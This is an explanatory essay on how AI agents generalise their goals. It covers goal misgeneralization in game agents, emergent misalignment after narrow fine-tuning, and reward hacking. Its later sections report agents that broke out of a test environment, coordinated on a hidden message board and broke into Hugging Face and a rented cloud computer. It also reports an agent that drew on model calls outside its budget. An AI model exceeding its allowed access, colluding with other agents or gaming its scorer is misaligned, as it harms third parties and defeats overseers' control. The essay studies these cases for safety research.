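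Editing the channels gave only partial control over the mouse. Moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The mouse also sometimes ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. The network therefore contains something very like a represented target, but under some conditions that target has little influence. This is close to what shard theory describes. Alex Turner, who helped to develop that theory, also worked on this study.

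### Making the rare cases count

If a few revealing levels can correct a goal, developers need a way to find them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) starts from a weakness in the usual training objective of maximising average reward.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average, and one that seeks the cheese earns 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can end with either. Now consider regret, defined for each maze as

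regret = best possible reward − reward the agent earns

In the one maze that reveals its goal, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1, the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore favour training against an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Once such levels make up half of the training, the corner-seeking mouse earns only 0.5 on average, so the training signal to change it is strong. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its reward will be within the same margin of the best possible after any shift to other levels of the same game.

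In their experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were revealing in two of the three games, and about 1% in the third. The 2% that brought a large improvement in CoinRun falls between these figures. In the cheese-and-corner game, all the adversarial methods reached the intended goal when 1% of levels were revealing. Training with the most capable adversary, which could alter levels and calculate the exact best possible reward for each, was robust in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

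That exact calculation isn't available for most real tasks. On the keys and chests task, training with the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when the adversary had to estimate the best possible reward from experience. The agent rarely got high rewards by luck in levels with few chests, so the adversary probably underestimated the best possible reward there and missed the levels that mattered. The method also needs a correct reward in the revealing levels and a way to produce them. For example, if the adversary can't create levels with the cheese away from the corner, it can't train the mouse to look for the cheese.

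### Forecasting a goal from the training history

Prevention requires control over training, but an observer without that control might still predict a goal from what the system trained on. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this with agents that learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. After training, Brown and Young offered the agents 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from all training, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

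Each agent's choices outside its training were mostly consistent with one another, although the training did not require this and the agent's makers had not chosen which objects it would prefer. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference in their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the rest.

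Agents often relied on shape more than colour, and they kept goals from the first stage after the second. In a simplified version of Brown and Young's model of how this happens, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises the current target's value to a fixed level and divides the increase between its colour and shape according to how readily the network learns each. Suppose the fixed level is 4 and shape gains three times as much as colour.

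| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 3 |

After the first stage, a black cross is already worth 3, so the second stage can add only 1, and the colour black gets a quarter of that. When offered a red ring and a black ring, the agent trained in both stages will choose the red one in about 68% of the cases where it reaches either. An observer who knew only that it last trained on a black cross would predict that it would choose the black ring more often.

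Brown and Young used the full model, which has 57 fitted constants, for 298 agents. When it was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences in preferences. All the agents used the same type of network and the same training method, with one run for each training history.

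Features that are strong in one set-up may not be strong in another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, going by colour. To forecast which features a network's goal will depend on, an observer would therefore first need to measure which features that kind of network picks up.

### Narrow training with broad effects

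A tester can see a game agent's goals on a map, but can only infer a language model's aims from what it writes or does. Further training can also change those aims in unexpected ways. In the best-known example, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with security flaws, could make it behave badly on tasks unrelated to code (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

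*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a later case, in which researchers fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of its answers rated as misaligned rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal signals in a direction that had represented honesty before the fine-tuning. One method raised the honesty score to 79.4% but left 24.2% of answers misaligned, and another raised it to 74.6% but left 20.8% misaligned. So the fine-tuning had left the model's representation of honesty usable, and dishonesty was only part of the problem.

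*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts surveyed before the emergent misalignment result was published failed to predict it. They could have known exactly what was in the fine-tuning data without reliably knowing what a model would learn from it.

How broad the change is is still debatable. Some readers doubted that bad advice on one subject leading to bad advice on another counts as broad. Soligo replied that this partly depends on definitions, and that her group uses "domain" to mean a subject area, such as medicine. A model can give bad advice on both medicine and finance and still be doing only one kind of task, answering requests for advice. The evidence that the change spreads across subjects is therefore stronger than the evidence that it spreads across every kind of behaviour.

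In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related effect after reinforcement learning. They found that a model which had learned to reward hack in programming tasks also became misaligned more broadly. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program pass its tests without working properly. Brown and Young count the study among several in which further training on a new objective led to unexpected and often worrying behaviour. The result matters for prediction because reward hacking, unlike fine-tuning on harmful advice, can arise during training without anyone intending it.

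### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice could learn the rule "give bad advice about medicine", which fits the data perfectly and doesn't affect its behaviour on other subjects. To find out why models don't learn this rule, Soligo, Turner and colleagues first trained models that did. Their research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes fine-tuning models on bad medical advice while penalising any change in their answers on other subjects. The resulting models gave bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere. Training can therefore reach the narrow solution, but only with an added constraint such as this penalty.

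The penalty used a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

In one common form of the divergence, p is the original model's probability for each possible answer and q is the new model's. If the original model gives sound financial advice 99% of the time and a broadly changed model does so 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.46. For a model that has changed only its medical advice, the divergence on financial questions is zero.

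Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions and found the general one "measurably more stable and more efficient". An efficient solution fits the training data with a smaller change to the model, and a stable one loses less of its fit when disturbed. Efficiency in this sense also explains why a network tends to learn the rotation circuit rather than a table of sums.

As an invented example, suppose the broad change needs weights whose squares sum to 4, and the narrow change needs 9 because it must also recognise medical questions. With a weight decay of 0.1, the penalties are half the decay times these sums, or 0.2 and 0.45. Both changes fit the medical examples equally well, so training favours the broad one, whose total loss is 0.25 lower. The KL penalty adds 0.46 to the broad change's loss for each unit of the penalty's strength, so above a strength of about 0.54 training favours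 the narrow change.

In this example, adding more medical examples would make no difference, since both solutions fit all of them. Longer training wouldn't favour the narrow solution either, and if the developers removed the KL penalty and kept training, a narrow model would tend to drift towards the broad one. Dataset size affects which solution a model learns only if it changes how efficient one of them is, as it did for the table of sums. These predictions come from a simple picture, and a real model may not follow them, for instance if it memorises a small training set answer by answer.

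One reader of the update suggested that the difference arises because a conditional policy has to link the output to something in the input, whereas a change of personality applies to every input and needs no link. The boundary isn't sharp, because some personalities are conditional. For example, someone might be honest about easy problems and cheat on hard ones.

The size of the change that suffices points the same way. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in a model with 14 billion weights by adding "rank-1 adapters" to nine of its layers. A rank-1 adapter responds to one pattern v in the signals x entering a layer and adds one pattern u to the layer's output:

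added output = (v · x) × u

For a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, the adapter adds 10,000 numbers to the existing 25 million. That can hardly store a collection of harmful answers, so the adapter is more likely to strengthen something the model could already do. An adapter can be narrow if v responds only to medical questions, and training with the KL penalty did produce narrow ones.

### What the cases imply for the rival views

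The game agents support one part of the view that associates skill with general planning. In Shah's summary, selecting a system for its abilities does not determine what it uses them for, and the CoinRun agent is a small example of this. But Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate an agent that searches for ways to reach its goal, and running right takes little planning. The agents' goals were also easier to change than that view's more pessimistic defenders would suggest, at least once somebody knew what to vary. This doesn't help a developer who has never thought of moving the coin, and for a research system, a great many things would stay constant in training.

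The maze is the best evidence for Matt MacDermott's view that competence can rest on separate habits. The mouse navigates equally well wherever it goes, and a few distances largely determine whether it goes for the cheese. The agent that fetches a blue key to open a lock that isn't there also seems to act from habit. Gillen would expect more capable systems to notice and correct such wasted effort, but these agents are too simple to be used to test that.

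MacDermott's "blah" thought experiment and emergent misalignment are consistent if a network learns a condition when its training data include examples on both sides of it, and otherwise tends to leave the condition out. MacDermott expected his model to learn a simple if-then rule, but it also trains on ordinary prompts, where answering "blah" would be wrong. The models with emergent misalignment were fine-tuned only on bad advice, so they had no such examples to teach them the rule "give bad advice if the question is medical", which has the same form. In CoinRun, the random coins provided such examples by showing the agent levels where running to the end was not enough.

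This also fits the argument by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann that goals spread because restrictions take extra capacity to represent. The comparison of narrow and broad solutions is the most direct evidence so far that they do. It is weaker evidence for Ngo's further idea that a system merges its values into a few broad ones, because no experiment here shows two values merging, and in the agents that Brown and Young trained, the old aim remained alongside the new one.

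A system can learn to treat two situations differently if training has contrasted them. Otherwise, behaviour learned in one will probably extend to the other according to whichever features the network learns most easily, and these may not be the features a person would choose.

### A goal or a habit?

"The agent wants to reach the end" and "the agent tends to move right" predict the same behaviour in nearly every CoinRun level, so telling them apart takes other evidence. Behaviour alone can still rule out some explanations. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable a path would be for an agent seeking some square with how probable it would be for an agent following a fixed set of responses. A path to the target's former location was about 8 million times as probable for the goal-seeking agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started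 elsewhere, the calculation gave only a 7% chance that the agent was goal-seeking. The method separates competent from incompetent behaviour, but it uses only the path, so it can't show whether the network represents its destination.

As with the tests for planning, finding a representation of something isn't enough to show that the agent pursues it. In the network that Hilton and colleagues examined, the estimated chance of completing a level once jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. That doesn't establish that the agent was pursuing coins, because the estimate comes from the critic, and the permeable wall example showed how far an actor can diverge from its critic.

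The evidence from the mouse is better, because Mini and colleagues changed the representation and the mouse's destination changed with it. However, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* acknowledges that a network altered by an intervention may work in a way it never does by itself. In that paper, adding a constant to every number in one layer redirected the agent from the blue key to the green key 94% of the time. A second intervention mostly avoided this problem by setting some of the numbers to zero, a value they often have anyway. In every trial, it sent the agent to the region left unaltered.

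Even so, a represented target that guides movement could be part of a habit, such as "approach cheese that looks close", rather than a goal. To test this, researchers could change the represented position of the cheese, using only values that occur naturally, and then block the direct route so that the mouse must first move away from the new position to reach it. If the representation serves as a goal, the mouse should take the detour, wherever the position is and whatever else is in view. If it serves a habit of approaching nearby cheese, the mouse should lose interest as the detour takes it further away, and perhaps head for the corner.

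A similar test could work for a language model that has learned to give bad medical advice. Researchers could tell it that a pharmacist will catch any wrong dose. If the model only had a habit of giving bad advice, it would keep recommending wrong doses, but if it had a goal of harming the patient, it would switch to something the pharmacist wouldn't catch, such as advice to put off seeing a doctor. As in the tests for planning, the safeguards would have to be unfamiliar to the model. A model that was only imitating a villain from a story might also switch. To detect that, researchers would have to find where the model represents the outcome, replace that representation with one of a harmless outcome, and see whether the model's methods changed to match.

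## Whether research skill carries over to unauthorised means

Gillen and MacDermott centre their dispute on one case. An AI system is carrying out a six-month machine learning project with a fixed allowance of computing power, and it runs short. Gillen describes how it might then look for other sources, find some on a server that nobody has offered it, and try one way after another of getting access, from asking a person to breaking in. It would use the extra power if one of these worked, and otherwise look elsewhere or find a way to do without.

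Most of these steps have a legitimate counterpart in ordinary research. A researcher who lacks data looks for a dataset, writes to the people who hold it and, if they refuse, designs a study that needs less. Gillen sees no reason why a system that routinely takes the ordinary steps would treat the unauthorised ones differently. MacDermott imagines a system whose goal explains why it ran one experiment rather than another, but not why it ran an experiment instead of breaking into the server. Such a system might be able to break in but "not see any reason to".

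### Ability and propensity

Ability is what a system can do if it tries, and propensity is how readily it tries without being told to. MacDermott preferred to discuss the computing-power case in terms of propensity, though he wasn't sure how crisp the distinction was. Gillen agreed that propensity was what he had meant. Part of the difficulty is that "readily tries" covers two things:

P(gets the power) = P(thinks of the means) × P(tries it, having thought of it) × P(the attempt works)

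The last factor is ability. Gillen expects the first factor, the chance that a system thinks of the means, to be high in any good researcher, while MacDermott thinks it could be close to zero for tactics that were absent from training. Suppose a system thinks of the means in 20% of projects, tries it in a tenth of those, and succeeds in half its attempts. It gets the power in 1% of projects. If its successor is better at breaking in and every attempt works, the figure rises to 2% with no change in propensity. An observer who counted only successes would think the new system was twice as willing to use the means.

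A strong propensity to cheat can also make a model's ability hard to measure. Fortune (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do unaided, could not confidently assess OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often.

### How far is the server from the training data?

Gillen claimed that in any truly novel six-month project he could find more than ten parts, mostly the creative ones, that differ more from the training data than the path to the extra computing power does. He argued that a system that can handle those parts should have no trouble with the path, and he expected it to try that path because it has practised getting past obstacles in general. MacDermott had no refutation ready but thought there must be something better than an intuitive notion of "different".

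Gillen later argued that the choice of measure hardly matters. In his account, a learner finds patterns such as "identify the knowledge this plan needs" only after training on millions of very diverse scenarios, because the first solution it reaches is closer to memorisation. Once learned, a general pattern often applies well beyond the training cases. He thinks the computing-power case doesn't require generalising that far, because it closely resembles situations that come up in research every day.

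MacDermott replied that this depends a great deal on how the learner stores and retrieves what it knows. If a system kept its knowledge as an explicit list of statements and had unlimited time, "look through the whole list for anything useful" would be a natural pattern to learn, and it would generalise as Gillen expects. But a language model with the reversal curse can name Tom Cruise's mother and yet, given her name, fail to name her son. Such a model would find it much easier to trick Cruise into thinking it knew his mother than to trick her into thinking it knew her son. Both plans use the same fact and the same sort of reasoning, so a measure based on their content would put them at the same distance from the training data.

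Gillen answered that the procedure for working out a plan is always available, even when the facts it needs are hard to reach. The remaining dispute is whether the system has to retrieve the idea of getting computing power from elsewhere, or whether its usual procedure will produce that idea whenever the system runs short.

The example below shows why the choice of measure could matter. Its scores are invented and run from 0, for an aspect that training covered fully, to 1, for one that is completely new.

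| Aspect of the situation | A creative research step | Taking computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Kind of obstacle | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Kind of action | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Who owns the resource | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.6 |

With equal weights, the research step is further from training than taking the power, as Gillen says. If the network gives ownership twice the weight of the other aspects, the research step stays at 1.8 but taking the power rises to 2.6, so the order reverses. If the network gives ownership no weight, taking the power falls to 0.6 and is hardly new. The maze agents that Brown and Young trained relied on shape more than colour, which nobody could have predicted from the mazes. Training may not lead a network to give ownership any weight if the network has never had to treat its own resources differently from other people's.

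One possible measure is how small a change to a network's current weights would produce the new behaviour. Gillen suggested in the dialogue, when discussing the "blah" example, that this is probably what counts in a neural network. Researchers could train one copy of a model until it took the extra power and another until it made a comparable creative step, then compare the sizes of the two changes. This would at least reflect how the network learns. Soligo and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that giving bad advice in general took a smaller change than giving bad medical advice alone.

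This measure of distance has two faults. In many networks, one can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out without altering any output, so the size of a change in the weights depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. The measure also shows how easily a system could learn to take the power, not how likely it is to do so without being taught. Gillen and MacDermott did not try this measure, and they left the question of distance open.

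### Agents outside their assigned scope

In 2026, AI agents went beyond the means they had been given. The largest case began in ExploitGym, an OpenAI test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have had no internet access got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its part in the incident two days later.

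Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Of the agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined.

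The agents already had a way to produce the answer that the test asked for, but they believed that the scorer would reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. They usually joined the attack for this reason, rather than to steal answers. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents had found the answer, and the attack could not have raised their scores.

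The incident also contains something close to the computing-power example. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, mentions in his summary of the investigation that obtaining shared infrastructure was among the agents' other reasons. Agents also took over a cloud computer that another company's customer was renting, and worked from it.

A smaller case is even more relevant, because the agent's task was AI research. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which an agent has a fixed budget for building a better AI system. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found a way to call other models without drawing on that budget, and it checked its balance before and after each request to confirm this. The researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, and excluded it from their results. The agent had not yet submitted a system, so the run doesn't show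 whether it would have used the free calls for its project or was only testing what was possible.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions online. Reports like these show that the behaviour occurs in models from several companies, but we can't calculate its rate from them, because nobody has counted the runs in which it could have happened but didn't.

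### Two readings of the July incident

On the general-planning view, the agents were trying to pass the test, found the intended way blocked, and looked for other ways until they found some. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

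The habits view explains the agents' behaviour by what they had done in training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. Some of this probing was rewarded, which made it more likely to happen again, and its rate rose over one training run that contributed to the main model. Agents had also been leaving each other messages during training since May. An impossible task was the kind of situation in which probing had been rewarded before, and the 93% figure fits this view equally well. The behaviour OpenAI describes also resembles the broader misalignment that Anthropic found after models learned to reward hack.

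The agents' persistence after they had the answer favours planning over habit. Most of the cheating OpenAI found in training was looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files, and such a habit should have stopped once the agent had its answer. Attacking a company to learn how to get a cheat past a scorer involves a much longer chain of means and ends. This inference depends on METR's account of the motive, however. OpenAI's summary puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, which would be closer to the cheating seen in training.

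The agents also recovered from a setback. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been using to communicate, which cleared their messages, and blocked some of the ways they had abused it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a different way to leave messages. This is what Gillen means by getting past a new obstacle. But the model mainly responsible had trained while the earlier message board existed, so only the way of recreating the board had to be new.

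One of the leading agents assigned others to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to exploit. When they found no connection, it seemed to drop the attack. Dropping a method that no longer serves a goal is good evidence that an agent is steering towards an outcome. METR cautions that the record of this agent stops soon afterwards, so the agent may have run out of budget instead.

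The number of participants is weaker evidence for planning than it seems, because far fewer agents came up with methods independently than took part. Another agent, 38148c, found the first working credentials and later made the discovery that set off the main attack. Participation on the board then climbed from about 20% to over 90%. Hundreds of agents were following a lead that others had posted, and METR found that they did so partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

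The model's behaviour under different instructions favours the habits view. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that customers get. The model's knowledge was the same in both conditions, so its propensity depended heavily on context. However, a planner that took its instructions seriously would also change its behaviour, and the different software may have removed some opportunities to compromise other systems.

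How the behaviour began is some evidence against the habits view. Reward can strengthen an action only after a system has produced it, so the habits view does not yet explain the first unauthorised messages. OpenAI believes they grew out of training in which agents had an authorised tool for working together and benefited from using it. If so, the agents learned a skill with permission and then used it without permission before they had been rewarded for doing so. Gillen's argument predicts this kind of spread, though the change here was small, from one way of sending messages to another.

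MacDermott expected restraint only if a tactic like taking computing power was missing from the training data. In the July incident, training had included and rewarded similar tactics, and the test called for breaking into software. Neither view predicts restraint under those conditions. The incident is strong evidence against the assumption that capable agents stay within their assigned means by default, but it doesn't show how well their skill would carry over to unfamiliar tactics.

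### A test with means absent from training

To tell the views apart, researchers would need an unauthorised means that the system could not have learned, and they could invent one. Suppose an agent does research in a simulated laboratory where, under rules written for the test, coloured markers on a chart determine how much computing time each team gets. The agent can take another team's time by moving that team's marker. It needs more time than it has to complete its task, but its instructions are to use only its own.

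The researchers would first measure ability by telling some copies of the agent to move the marker. Suppose these copies succeed in 60% of runs, compared with 90% for copies told to use a familiar unauthorised means. Suppose also that agents without such instructions use the familiar means in 45% of runs, half the rate of those told to. If they were equally willing to move the marker, they would do so in 30% of runs, or 60 out of 200. A result near zero would suggest that the behaviour depends on familiarity.

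It could also mean that the agent thought of moving the marker and decided against it. A third condition would help, with rules that let teams borrow each other's time by moving markers.

| Kind of system | Familiar, unauthorised | New, permitted | New, unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| General planner without restraint | often | often | often |
| General planner that respects limits | rarely | often | rarely |
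| System relying on learned tactics | often | rarely | rarely |

In another version, extra computing time would not help with the task. A system that plans should then leave the marker alone, while one acting from a habit triggered by running short of time might still move it.

Only the training record can show which tactics have earned rewards, so whoever runs the test needs access to it. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and The Decoder reports that METR has called for inquiries into what drives such incidents and how training produced the behaviour. A developer could also run the test on copies of a model saved before the first rewarded case. If those copies could move the marker when told to but seldom did so otherwise, and later copies often moved it without being told, the rewards would be the likely cause.

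No means would be entirely new to a language model, because it has read about people borrowing, bargaining and stealing in many settings. Researchers could instead test a series of means, each less like anything in the model's training than the one before, and measure how often the model uses each, after allowing for its ability to do so. If the rate of use stayed level across the series, Gillen would be right that the means hardly matter for a system that can plan. If it fell, he and MacDermott could use the steepness of the fall to measure distance from training, based on how the system actually generalises.
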